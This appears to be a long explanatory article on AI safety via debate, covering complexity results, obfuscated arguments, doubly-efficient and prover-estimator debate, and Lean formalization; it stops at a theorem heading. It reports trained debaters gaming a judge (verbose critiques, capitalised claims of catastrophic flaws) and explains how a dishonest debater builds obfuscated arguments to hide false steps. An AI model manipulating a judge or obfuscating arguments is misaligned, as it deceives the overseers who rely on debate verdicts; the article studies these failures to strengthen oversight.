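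The converse holds too. A verifier that reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on those before it, can reach at most 2^ℓ positions across all its possible runs. When ℓ is a constant times log n, that number is polynomial. The debaters can then drop the rest of the transcript, and a table of polynomial size can list everything the verifier might do. The table can differ for each input length, so the class in the theorem is PSPACE/poly, which contains the problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory and a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the length of the input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that these are exactly the problems with a debate query complexity of O(log n).

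Counting positions also gives a lower bound on how many bits the verifier must read. If the answer can depend on any of the n input bits, the verifier must be able to reach all of them, which requires reading at least log₂(n) bits, or about 20 for an input of a million bits. Letting the verifier choose at random lowers this bound by only three bits.

According to the paper's conclusion, a million-bit input needs around 20 queries "regardless of the computational complexity" of the problem. This is too optimistic, since 20 is the minimum. If the original debate's verifier needs n³ gates, the protocol reads 63 bits. That is still very few, but reading a bit is not equivalent to making a human judgement. Most of the 23 bits in the example only name a gate. If a gate stood for a question to an expert, somebody would have to read the whole question, which could be thousands of bits long. Brown-Cohen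 and colleagues leave open how much work consulting human judgement would take.

They also draw a consequence for circuit theory. If the judge had to read at least log₂(n) + 6 bits for some function, log₂(s) + 3 would have to be at least that large, so any circuit for the function would need at least 8n gates. When the paper came out in February 2026, the best lower bound for an explicit function was about 5n, and a proof of 8n would have been a breakthrough. That comparison went out of date on 24 November, when an OpenAI model's paper on matrix multiplication included a proof that circuits for element distinctness, or checking that no two items in a list are the same, must grow faster than linearly. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not pointed this out, and that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed it while reading the paper. The proof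 is about a different kind of network, but *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that the bound carries over to ordinary circuits with two-input gates. The new bound doesn't show that the judge in a debate must read more bits, because a function can require large circuits without requiring the judge to read many bits.

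### The cost of perfect play

The judge doesn't have to run the whole program, but the honest debater does. In the million-step example, Bob can do this in a moment on a computer. With 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the debate still lasts only 100 rounds, but Bob needs the true state at step 2⁹⁹ before he can make his first choice. Computing it at a billion steps a second would take about 20 trillion years.

Particular problems may have shortcuts, as some counting problems do. But if debaters could play honestly in polynomial time for every problem in PSPACE, anyone could simulate both honest debaters and the verifier on one computer and get the verdict in polynomial time. PSPACE would then equal P, and debate would be unnecessary. Debate therefore lets the judge decide problems outside P only if the debaters can do more than polynomial-time computation.

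Theorists are confident that PSPACE is larger than P but have not proved it. Proving P ≠ NP would prove it, since PSPACE contains NP. In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow thinks the proof provides no technique for separating the ordinary classes and that P versus NP is still far out of reach (*VP ≠ VNP*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Aaronson wrote the next day that a proof of P ≠ NP now feels close (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026).

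Estimating how fast the computing time must grow has also become harder. Theorists used to base many estimates on the exponential-time hypothesis (ETH), which implies that satisfiability takes exponential time even for very simple kinds of formula. In October 2026 OpenAI proved the hypothesis false, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time, which grows slightly more slowly than an exponential. This makes no difference in practice, because the new algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, as Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, and no computer could store a formula that large.

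Near-perfect play is possible in very small games, and Irving and colleagues used one for their only machine-learning experiment in 2018. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit, and one claimed its true value while the other claimed a false one. They took turns revealing pixels to a judge, an image classifier that saw only those pixels. The classifier was right 59.4 per cent of the time when given six random pixels, and the honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels. The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge freely. This much search was feasible because the debate was only six moves long.

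The theorem assumes players that nobody can build for the problems that make it impressive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues start their 2023 paper from this limitation, pointing out that the original honest strategy may have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. A real Bob might have good evidence that Alice's final state is wrong and still not know which half of the computation to dispute.

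## How a false argument can be too hard to refute

An obfuscated argument contains a few false steps among a great many true ones. Neither debater can feasibly find the false ones, even if both know that the conclusion is wrong. Theorists had worried about this possibility for years before researchers saw it happen in debates between people.

### Physics debates between people

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports experiments in which people played every role in an AI debate. Researchers, collaborators and paid contractors debated physics problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The first judges, recruited online, were often inattentive. The team then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges could follow an argument but could not solve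 the debate problems themselves.

Dishonest debaters kept finding ways to cause trouble, and the team kept changing the rules to stop them:

| What dishonest debaters did | Rule the team added |
|---|---|
| Gave vague answers and steered away from weak points | Each side states a set of claims, the other objects, and the debate continues on one claim and its objection |
| Made true claims that were misleading when taken together | Debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
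| Changed the meaning of a word halfway through | Cross-examination |
| Asked the same question over and over | Choosing where the debate goes next costs a few points |
| Exaggerated their certainty | Debaters score points for accurate probabilities |
| Relied on two claims that could not both be true | Debaters judge the second claim on the assumption that the first is true |

Whether a debater gains by exaggerating a probability depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98 per cent while the dishonest one says 99.99 per cent. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 per cent of the time. With a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater scores 0.02 points more than the honest one when the claim is true and 5.3 points less when it is false, so exaggeration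 loses on average.

None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano describe how to make one. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, and sounds like something an honest debater would say. The debater then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends both claims in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost any answer.

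In a simple example from logic, Alice argues for a false statement F by picking a statement A that neither debater can settle, then claiming both "A" and "if A, then F". The second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false, so exactly one is false, but Bob can't tell which. Alice can split each claim again using another statement that neither can settle, and exactly one of the resulting claims will still be false. After ten levels of splitting, Bob faces 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

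The team found it could build arguments of this kind for every physics question it was studying. This evidence is suggestive, but it consists of worked examples. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, the team said it had not tested this systematically. It also thought AI systems might be better than people at inventing such arguments.

### A number that nobody can factor

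Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography, which uses a 2,048-bit number N (about 617 digits) that someone made by multiplying two secret primes. RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can recover the primes from a number like this. Smaller numbers are no longer safe. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the two prime factors of an 896-bit number, which he found with the AI model Claude on 19 September 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that 2,048-bit keys remain secure.

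Alice claims that N is prime. Bob checks with the Miller–Rabin test, which raises a randomly chosen number to a large power and computes the remainder after division by N. Only certain remainders are possible if N is prime, so any other remainder proves that N is composite (has smaller factors). When N is composite, at least three quarters of the choices produce such a remainder. The test takes a computer a fraction of a second, but it doesn't reveal the factors.

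Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn this into a debate in which Alice divides the possible factors into q intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Suppose q is 10, the square root of N is about 1.5 × 10³⁰⁸, and both primes are 1,024 bits long. The smaller prime must then be between about 1.25 × 10³⁰⁸ and 1.5 × 10³⁰⁸, so Alice divides this range into ten intervals. (Ten equal intervals from 1 to N would not confuse Bob, because both primes would be in the first.) Suppose also that the smaller prime is about 1.3317 × 10³⁰⁸, though neither debater knows this.

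1. Alice's first interval runs from 1.250 to 1.275 (times 10³⁰⁸), the next from 1.275 to 1.300, and so on. Nine of her ten claims are true. The fourth, for 1.325 to 1.350, is false. All ten look about equally likely to Bob, so he guesses, with roughly a 10 per cent chance of being right.
2. If Bob guessed wrong, Alice is now defending a true claim. She divides that interval into ten, all ten of her new claims are true, and Bob can no longer win. If he guessed right, she divides 1.325 to 1.350 into ten. The prime is in the third part, from 1.3300 to 1.3325, and Bob has to guess again.

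Bob has about a 1 per cent chance of guessing right twice, and even then the remaining interval would contain about 2.5 × 10³⁰⁵ numbers. His chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about 1 in 10²⁰.

### The step that breaks

The halving game breaks when Bob has to pick the half he disputes, because he would have to factor N to find Alice's false claim. Alice can make her ten claims without knowing anything about the factors, since she only has to write "no factor here" ten times. Debate needs refuting a lie to be easier than telling it, but here it is much harder.

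Bob can find the false claim by guessing, but too rarely to train with. Suppose every claim splits into q sub-claims for d levels, and only one claim at the bottom is false. If Bob picks at random, he finds it about once in q^d debates. With q = 10 and d = 3, an honest Alice wins all of 1,000 debates and a dishonest one wins about 999. Training would have to detect that one-in-a-thousand difference, which shrinks tenfold with each extra level.

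The same thing can happen without any cryptography if the debaters rely on what they learned from data. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models this knowledge as a second oracle, which can also answer "I don't know". Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps and a human-readable justification of any one step takes another 1,000. If Bob can pick the wrong step, Alice expands only that one, and the debaters handle 2,000 steps instead of a million. But if the second oracle answers "I don't know" at every step, Alice can fill in the answers herself and get exactly one wrong. Bob then has to check all 1,000 justifications, which together take a million steps.

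Barnes and Christiano concluded that their earlier hopes had been too optimistic. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in the class MA. This is a version of NP in which the person checking a written proof may use random choices and accept a small chance of error. It is far short of the PSPACE and NEXP results for unlimited debaters. (Debate can still work when the debaters write out the full argument, as the next section explains.)

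### Why the judge cannot reject such arguments

Barnes and Christiano do not think the factoring trick would fool a real judge. Bob could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime, so his failure to find one is weak evidence that the number is prime. He could also present the Miller–Rabin calculation as his own argument. It takes a few thousand multiplications, and he can check any of them.

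The physics arguments had no such giveaway. They were long, and one false step could ruin them, but the same was true of the honest arguments. The team drew two honest arguments as trees, each with around 30 claims and less than half filled in. At the ends of the branches, the two sides' confidence in a claim differed by at most about 100 per cent against 96 per cent. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim, which is probably too much to expect.

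The judge also could not identify false arguments by looking for ones that differ from the debater's real reasons. An honest expert may know the answer from long experience with similar problems, but have to construct a different, longer argument for someone without that experience.

Suppose Alice presents an argument with 1,000 steps, and Bob says it must contain a mistake but can't find it. If each step has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one mistake. If the chance per step is 0.001 per cent, this falls to 1 per cent. A judge who checks ten steps will almost certainly find nothing wrong in either case. If the judge sides with Alice whenever Bob can't point to an error, Alice can win with an obfuscated argument. If the judge sides with Bob, he can defeat any long and delicate argument, even a sound one, by saying it must contain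 a mistake.

One reader suggested that the honest debater start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The team agreed that this was the obvious next step but expected the same difficulty. For example, a physicist may feel that an approach to a problem will get messy but be unable to prove this to a layperson.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes testing Alice with a planted question. Bob multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a given interval. He knows the answer, so he can catch the copy if it lies. If it admits that it doesn't know, that suggests Alice doesn't know about N either. The test works only if the copy can't distinguish planted questions from real ones, and for some problems Bob can't make a planted question. For example, with certain puzzles based on cryptographic hashes, it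 is hard to produce even one puzzle together with its solution. Even when Bob can plant a question, someone has to show that it is about as hard as the real one, and according to the post's discussion, nobody knew how to define this similarity usefully.

### Signs of obfuscation in a running debate

An overseer can't diagnose obfuscation from one transcript, but can look for several signs:

- Bob is confident that the conclusion is false but gives every sub-claim about the same small chance of being wrong. A reader of the 2020 report noticed this in the debate about the ball, where the honest debater's probabilities were what anyone would give who knew only that the conclusion was false.
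- When the same debate runs again, Bob attacks a different sub-claim each time.
- Nearly every step that the judge checks is correct, although there is good outside evidence against the conclusion.
- The sub-claims are harder than the original question, as factoring is harder than testing for primality. Fresh copies of Alice can't answer them, or contradict each other.

Giving Bob more computing time also helps. The discussion under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that mild obfuscation may be common in tasks such as "find me the best X", where Alice offers the best answer she has found so far and knows that more work might turn up a better one. Bob can often win these debates if he has more resources, so the overseer can check whether the verdict changes when one side gets more. However, no realistic amount of extra time would let Bob factor a 2,048-bit number.

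A dishonest Bob can fake the first two signs by pretending to be sure that a sound argument is wrong, so they justify discarding the verdict but don't show that Alice's answer is false.

### Do language models obfuscate?

There is little direct evidence on whether debates tend towards obfuscation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think they may in some settings, but they base this on the human debates of 2020. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, still described the problem as an area of active research.

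The failures that researchers have reported in trained debaters are cruder. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a language model to play both Alice and Bob on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer until he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. In a post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that even with a limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters and told the judge that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. In these cases the critic manipulates the judge, whereas obfuscation is a way for Alice to defend a false answer. The experiment also gave Alice little opportunity to obfuscate, since the judge read her whole solution and the debate did not split it into ever smaller claims.

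Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, came closer to the right conditions. They trained small language models, with one to eight billion parameters, on prover-estimator debate, a protocol designed to resist obfuscation, using questions about long passages. The training failed, and in a sample debate, Alice's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, while Bob gave probabilities near 50 per cent at every level. Bob's answers look a bit like the first sign of obfuscation, but a weak model that can't follow the passage would also give them. The debates were also shallow, and Guan and Hou neither measured obfuscation nor built a test with deliberately hidden flaws. They recommend running such a test, with deep arguments and sub-claims that take a lot of work to check, once the debaters can learn the basic game.

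## Debate when the full argument can be written out

In the factoring debate, Alice made ten claims about ten enormous intervals, and Bob had to pick one without knowing what was in any of them. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by making Alice write out her whole argument, in steps small enough for a person to judge, before Bob picks. They call the method doubly-efficient debate because it limits the computation needed by both the honest debater and the verifier, whereas the 2018 theorem limited only the verifier's.

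### Pointing to one wrong step

The task is a plan M that takes T steps, some of which ask the human judge a question. Assume for now that the judge always gives the same answer to the same question. Alice says that the plan's output is "yes", and Bob disputes it:

1. Alice writes a transcript of all T steps, filling in the answer she expects the judge to give to each question.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier lines it depends on.
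3. The verifier reads only those lines and checks the step. If the step is a question for the judge, the verifier asks it. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

This is the circuit protocol described earlier, with human judgements allowed as steps.

Honest play wins for the same reason as before. Unlimited computing power doesn't help a dishonest Alice, because any transcript with a wrong last line must contain a wrong step. Bob finds the error by running the plan himself and looking for the first line where Alice's transcript differs from his. He can check each line with one step of computation or one prediction of what the judge would say.

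Their Theorem 5.3 gives the costs for a plan with T steps and questions of l bits:

- An honest debater needs O(T log T) time, which is only slightly more than it takes to run the plan.
- The verifier needs O(l log T) time.
- The judge answers O(1) questions, meaning a fixed number that doesn't grow with T. In this protocol it is at most one.

Suppose the plan has a billion steps and each question is 10,000 bits long, or around 200 words. Ignoring constant factors, an honest debater performs about 30 billion operations, the verifier performs about 300,000, and the judge reads one question.

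The halving game is also doubly efficient if the plan is short enough for the debaters to run, but its verifier has to read complete memory states.

These counts are for training. Once the system is in use, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep running the debate without any human answers, and people would trust Alice's output unless Bob objected. If Bob had stopped looking for errors, he would let false answers through, and no judge would notice them.

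The theorem also requires an honest Alice to be extremely accurate. If she predicts the judge correctly 99.9 per cent of the time and the plan includes 1,000 questions, she will make one mistake on average, and Bob can win by pointing to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may assume AI systems are more accurate than they are, and leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

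### A judge whose answers vary

Experts disagree about whether a study has a "clear" flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this disagreement by asking a randomly chosen person for their judgement, so each question has some probability of getting a "yes".

The basic protocol breaks down with a judge like this. If three quarters of experts would call study 417 flawed, both answers are plausible, and Alice can write down whichever suits her. By doing this for a thousand studies she could reach almost any conclusion without writing a single line that Bob could call wrong. The second protocol therefore makes Alice state probabilities and leaves the answers to chance. For each line of the transcript:

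1. Alice states the probability p̂ that the line is a "yes", given the lines before it.
2. Each debater asks a fresh copy of the other, which can't see the rest of the debate, for a random number between 0 and 1. The two numbers are then added and any whole part dropped, so 0.83 and 0.59 give 0.42.
3. If the result is at most p̂, Alice writes "yes". Otherwise she writes "no".
4. Bob lets the debate continue or stops it. If he stops it, the verifier puts the question to many randomly chosen people. Alice wins if the share who say "yes" is close enough to p̂, and Bob wins if it isn't.

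If Bob never stops the debate, the last line is the verdict.

If either of the two numbers is truly random and independent of the other, the result is random too, so neither debater can steer the answers alone. The copies must not see each other's numbers, because a copy that knew the other number was 0.83 could choose its own to produce any result it wanted. For steps that need no human judgement, such as a line of arithmetic, p̂ should be 0 or 1, and the verifier can check it by doing the arithmetic.

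In the caffeine review, the plan excludes studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice copies out the relevant passages of study 417 and says there is a 75 per cent chance that an expert would find a clear flaw. The random number is 0.42, which is below 0.75, so the transcript records a flaw and the review leaves the study out. If Bob thinks only 40 per cent of experts would agree, he stops the debate, and the verifier asks the experts. The verifier checks only whether 75 per cent was right, so Bob can't win by complaining that the study was unlucky to be left out. If Alice's probability is accurate, she passes the check at least 98 per cent of the time, so a dishonest Bob gains very little by stopping her.

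### When small errors add up

The verifier can only estimate a probability from a sample, so small errors by Alice can go undetected. Suppose the plan outputs whether the number of flawed studies is odd, and all experts agree that none of the 1,000 studies is flawed. Alice should give a probability of 0 each time but gives 0.1 per cent. Detecting the error on any one study would take a very large sample. Yet the chance that the transcript has an odd number of flawed studies rises from 0 to 43 per cent.

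The theorem therefore needs a limit on how much such errors can matter. A plan is K-Lipschitz at the judge O if, for every input x and any other judge O′,

|P[Mᴼ(x) = 1] − P[Mᴼ′(x) = 1]| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any question).

If K is 2 and no answer's probability is off by more than 1 percentage point, the probability that the output is "yes" is off by less than 2 points. Every plan satisfies the condition for some K, which is at worst proportional to T. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that small errors barely affect the average of many answers but can ruin their exclusive-or (whether the number of "yes" answers is odd). They argue that computing such a sensitive result precisely would mean little anyway, because any estimate of what people think contains small errors.

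The table gives approximate values of K for several plans with questions about 1,000 items. The last column uses the paper's formula, explained in the next part, to calculate how many judgements the verifier needs when Bob stops the debate.

| What the plan outputs | K | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| The answer about one decisive study | 1 | 20 million |
| A majority vote, with 90 per cent of experts saying "yes" about each study | 2.3 | 105 million |
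| A majority vote, with experts split almost evenly about each study | 25 | 12 billion |
| "Yes" only if all 1,000 passages of a contract are acceptable, when lawyers agree about each | 1,000 | 20 trillion |
| Whether the number of flawed studies is odd, when experts agree about each | 1,000 | 20 trillion |

The first row shows how this condition differs from the robustness that Chen and colleagues need for spot-checks. A plan that depends on one answer is not robust in their sense, but its K is only about 1, and Bob can point directly to a lie about that answer. The Lipschitz condition is a problem for plans in which tiny errors in many answers push the result the same way.

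By Theorem 6.2, a K-Lipschitz plan has a debate protocol with completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. An honest debater needs O(K²T log T) time, the verifier needs O(K² + l log T) time, and people answer O(K²) questions. Since asking the plan's questions directly takes at most T judgements, debate saves human judgements only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. For the nearly tied majority vote, K grows in proportion to the square root of T, so the theorem offers no saving however many studies there are.

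The proof treats an Alice who slightly misstates her probabilities as an honest Alice with a slightly different judge. The protocol sets d = 150K and is designed to catch errors well before they reach 1/d. If every error is below 1/d, the Lipschitz condition ensures that the output's probability changes by less than K/d, or 1/150. The original plan gives the right output with probability above 2/3. Brown-Cohen and colleagues subtract 1/150, allow for unlucky samples, and still get a probability of at least 3/5.

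### Twenty million judgements

The paper describes O(K²) as a constant amount of human judgement when K is fixed, but a constant can be very large. When Bob stops the debate, the verifier collects

r = 192d² log 100

judgements, where the logarithm is the natural one. At K = 1, d is 150, so r is 192 × 22,500 × 4.6, or about 20 million. At ten seconds each, they would take one person about 28 years of full-time work, all to settle one dispute about one study. Asking about all 1,000 studies directly would take less than three hours. By this formula, debate starts to save judgements only when the plan asks more than 20 million questions, and that is with K = 1.

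The sample must be large because the test is strict. Alice loses if the share of experts who agree differs from her probability by 1/(4d), which is a sixth of a percentage point. For example, she loses if she said 75 per cent but only 74.8 per cent of the sample agree. To be safe, her own estimate has to be within about a twelfth of a point. The honest strategy in the proof reaches this accuracy by sampling simulated judgements, about 80 million of them per step for a plan of a million steps. A language model could state a probability directly, but it would need to be just as accurate.

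The number of judgements is this high largely because the constants in the proof are loose. With Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound on sampling error, the same accuracy takes a sixth as many judgements, or 3.3 million. Setting d to 15K instead of 150K cuts the number to about 33,000. The same proof then gives a completeness of about 0.576, still above one half, and a soundness of 0.46, still below it, though a majority verdict would need about six times as many debates for the same confidence. The dependence on K² is harder to avoid, because detecting an error of 1/d in a probability takes on the order of d² samples.

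These constants can determine whether debate needs fewer judgements than asking every question directly. Suppose a plan checks a contract's 1,000 clauses in pairs for contradictions, about 500,000 pairs in all, and outputs "yes" only if every pair is acceptable. With one judgement per pair, K is about 500,000 and debate is impractical. If the plan instead uses the majority answer of 101 lawyers on each pair, and at least 90 per cent of lawyers would agree about every pair, K falls to about 5. Asking all the questions directly would then take about 50 million judgements. Debate would take 500 million by the printed formula, but only about 830,000 with the tighter constants. Repetition helps here, unlike with spot-checks, because Bob can point to the one pair that Alice lied about.

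### The computer-checked version

Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, announced a proof of Theorem 6.2 in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. He called the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step". The Lean version uses different constants from the printed one, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues tell readers to trust the Lean constants if in doubt. The figure of 20 million therefore follows from the printed protocol and is not a reliable estimate of what a real one would require.

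The Lean version also takes its random numbers from an outside source, whereas in the paper they come from the debaters. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the guide to the code, the Lean proof covers the protocol's correctness and the number of questions to the oracle, but not the paper's claims about other computing time. The Lean theorem is slightly stronger than the paper's because it requires the Lipschitz condition only for the input at hand, not for every input. Guan and colleagues loosened the robustness condition for spot-checks in the same way.

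The guide gives soundness as 3/5, which is how often the protocol stops a false claim, while the paper expresses the same thing as 2/5, which is how often a false claim gets through. When the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked whether the figures were marks out of five, Irving replied that they were probabilities of success and only needed to exceed one half.

The computer check rules out mistakes in the formal proof. It gives no evidence that human judgements behave like independent random draws, which the sampling step needs. (A later section covers judges who are systematically wrong.)

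### When Alice also supplies the solution

When people can only check an answer, as in the caffeine review without a ready-made plan, Alice first writes a proposed solution, called a witness. The debate is then about whether the witness passes the check. The resources required stay essentially the same, except that T is now the time it takes to check the solution.

Theorems 7.1 and 7.2, which cover fixed and variable judges, assume the honest debater already has a valid witness and don't count the work of finding it. Bob doesn't have to search for one either, since he only looks for a flaw in what Alice proposed. If Alice loses, her proposal has failed, but a better one may exist. An overseer who asks for a safe design and sees Alice lose every debate therefore can't conclude that no safe design exists.

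*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates why checking can be so expensive with the example of Robert Moses, who held no elected office but drafted New York State laws that gave him great power through a few key phrases. The legislators who sponsored and passed the laws didn't notice these phrases. Someone who wanted to be sure of such a law would have to pay knowledgeable lawyers to read all of it. The paper suggests that in a debate, an equally skilled opponent of Moses would point out the phrase. The judge would still need enough of the surrounding law to understand what the phrase did. If a phrase is dangerous only because of a definition 80 pages away, the question has to include both, and the plan has to contain a step that compares them.

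### Which tasks qualify

All of these theorems require an AI system to write out a complete, checkable argument, though nobody has to check it. At 100 lines a second, one copy of a model could write a million lines in under three hours, but a trillion lines would take it more than 300 years.

A literature review with written criteria easily meets this requirement, as does a contract that people can check one clause or one pair of clauses at a time. A pull request meets it for some claims. Alice can write out what a function does on one input, but a 64-bit input has about 18 billion billion possible values. To show that the function is right on all of them, she needs a general proof that the judge can follow.

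Counting the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ one number at a time doesn't qualify, because the transcript would be too long to write. In the factoring debate, Alice couldn't write out a search of her intervals either, so she could no longer win by claiming they contained no factor. Bob's Miller–Rabin calculation is short enough to write out, so the honest side could win with a plan based on that test.

The hardest cases arise when an AI system relies on learned shortcuts that would take too long to justify in writing, such as recognising a disease after training on millions of scans. If Alice writes only a summary and expands whichever part Bob disputes, he again has to choose between claims he can't check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to address this problem.

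## Prover-estimator debate: putting probabilities on sub-claims

In prover-estimator debate, Bob only has to estimate how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true. If Alice thinks one of his probabilities is wrong, she has to say which one and whether it is too high or too low. So Alice, rather than Bob, has to find an error, and she can't do that if she doesn't know where her own argument fails.

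Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in June 2025. In July 2026 they corrected its main theorem, which had relied on a faulty definition of stability.

### One debate, round by round

As in the earlier recursive debates, a claim splits into q sub-claims, each of those splits again, and so on for d levels. Everyone agrees beforehand on a rule for working out the answer to a claim from the answers to its sub-claims, such as a majority vote. The debate then goes like this:

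1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. The verifier draws a yes or no at random using Bob's probability, and Alice gets a small prize if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims. He can link them, for example by saying that if the first is false, the second probably is too.
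4. The verifier draws a set of answers from Bob's probabilities and applies the agreed rule. On average, the result is what Bob's new probabilities imply about the current claim. If they imply a higher figure than he gave before and Alice said "too low", she gains the difference. If she said "too high", she loses it. If she said "about right", nothing changes hands.
5. Alice picks a sub-claim, which becomes the current claim, and they go back to step 2.
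6. In the last round the judge answers the current claim directly, and Alice gains or loses the difference between the judge's answer and Bob's probability.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. He never argues, and the protocol has none of the counterarguments that the 2018 proposal relied on. The judge acts only in the last round. If the final claim concerns evidence that Alice has to supply, a copy of her that can't see the debate supplies it, so she can't tailor the evidence to the course of the debate.

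Suppose a claim is true if at least two of three pieces of evidence are true. Each piece is true if at least two of three further pieces are true, and the judge can check those further pieces directly. All the evidence is true, so the claim is too. Alice says the claim is true, and Bob, who is lying, gives it a 10 per cent chance of being true.

If Bob now admits that all three sub-claims are true, he contradicts his first estimate. His new probabilities imply that the answer is certainly yes, so that estimate was 90 points too low. Alice is rewarded because she said it was too low.

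Bob can do better by reducing his error gradually. He says there is a 90 per cent chance that exactly two of the three pieces are false, with each pair equally likely. This gives a 90 per cent chance that most of the pieces are false, which matches his first figure, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency check. But each piece belongs to only two of the three pairs, so its own chance of being false is 60 per cent. Bob has cut his error from 90 points to 60 without contradicting himself. If he does the same thing one level down, the error falls to 40 points before the judge looks at a piece of evidence and finds that it is true.

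Each retreat divides Bob's error by 1.5. The protocol compensates by multiplying the stakes by 1.5 in every round, ending at 1:

| When the truth comes out | Bob's error | Stake | Alice's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob admits it in the first round | 0.9 | 4/9 | 0.4 |
| Bob admits it in the second round | 0.6 | 2/3 | 0.4 |
| The judge settles it | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

Bob loses 0.4 in every case. With equal stakes, he would lose less the longer he kept retreating.

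### Stability

The factor of 1.5 is this argument's stability parameter, ρ (rho), which is lower for more robust arguments. Suppose Bob's probability for each sub-claim, taken on its own, is wrong by at most some amount e. The argument is ρ-stable if the resulting probability for the main claim is then wrong by at most ρ × e, however Bob links the sub-claims.

Suppose a majority vote combines three true pieces of evidence, and Bob gives each piece a 10 per cent chance of being false. He does the most damage by giving each pair a 5 per cent chance of being false together while the third piece is true. Each piece belongs to two pairs, so its chance of being false is still 10 per cent, but the majority's chance of failing is 15 per cent, or 1.5 times as high.

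Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare stability to a routine check in scientific meta-analysis, where researchers drop one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. The table gives ρ for several kinds of argument and compares ρ¹⁰ with the number of claims at the bottom of a tree ten levels deep.

| How the sub-claims decide the main claim | ρ | ρ¹⁰ | Claims at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
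| One of ten required steps is false, which refutes the whole | 1 | 1 | 10 billion |
| Majority of three, all true | 1.5 | 58 | 59,049 |
| Majority of three, one of them false | 2 | 1,024 | 59,049 |
| All ten steps are required, and all are true | 10 | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Majority of 99, with 50 true | 50 | about 10¹⁷ | about 10²⁰ |

The second row shows where the saving comes from. A majority of three is false only if at least two of the three claims are false. Each false claim in the tree therefore needs at least two false claims directly below it, so the top claim can be false only if at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of the 59,049 claims at the bottom are false, or about one in 58. In a chain of required steps, one false claim among ten billion is enough to make the top claim false.

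The first and fourth rows describe the same kind of argument from opposite sides. An Alice who says a program is broken needs one bug that she can identify, which makes a very stable argument. An Alice who says the program has no bugs, and supports this with a list of functions that all have to be right, has an unstable one. (ρ equals a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, which the next section uses to build a simpler protocol.)

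The rules fix ρ before the debate starts because the stakes have to grow by that factor. If Alice's argument is less stable than the rules assume, Bob can shrink his error faster than the stakes rise, and the guarantee for an honest Alice no longer holds.

### What Alice has to know

In the worked example, Alice knew that every piece of evidence was true. She needed to know this to say "too low" with confidence and to pick the piece that Bob had most underrated. The theorem makes this kind of knowledge a formal condition. Let 𝒜 be the set of strategies available to Alice, such as everything a network of her size can compute. A decomposition is 𝒜-provable if a single strategy in 𝒜 correctly answers every sub-claim in it, at every level.

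This demands less than doubly-efficient debate does, because Alice only has to be able to answer whichever part of the argument comes up. Even the model that learned to recognise a disease from scans might manage that. The condition is still strict, because Alice needs correct answers at every level of the argument. UK AISI lists finding a proof that tolerates a less accurate Alice as an open problem.

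The condition also rules out an algebraic trick. Shamir's proof showed how to spread a yes-or-no question over a huge number of points in a finite field. Irving remarked in an online discussion of the protocol that this would supply any amount of "independent evidence" for any claim, making every argument stable. Alice would not know how to evaluate most of that evidence, so the argument would not be 𝒜-provable.

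### The main theorem

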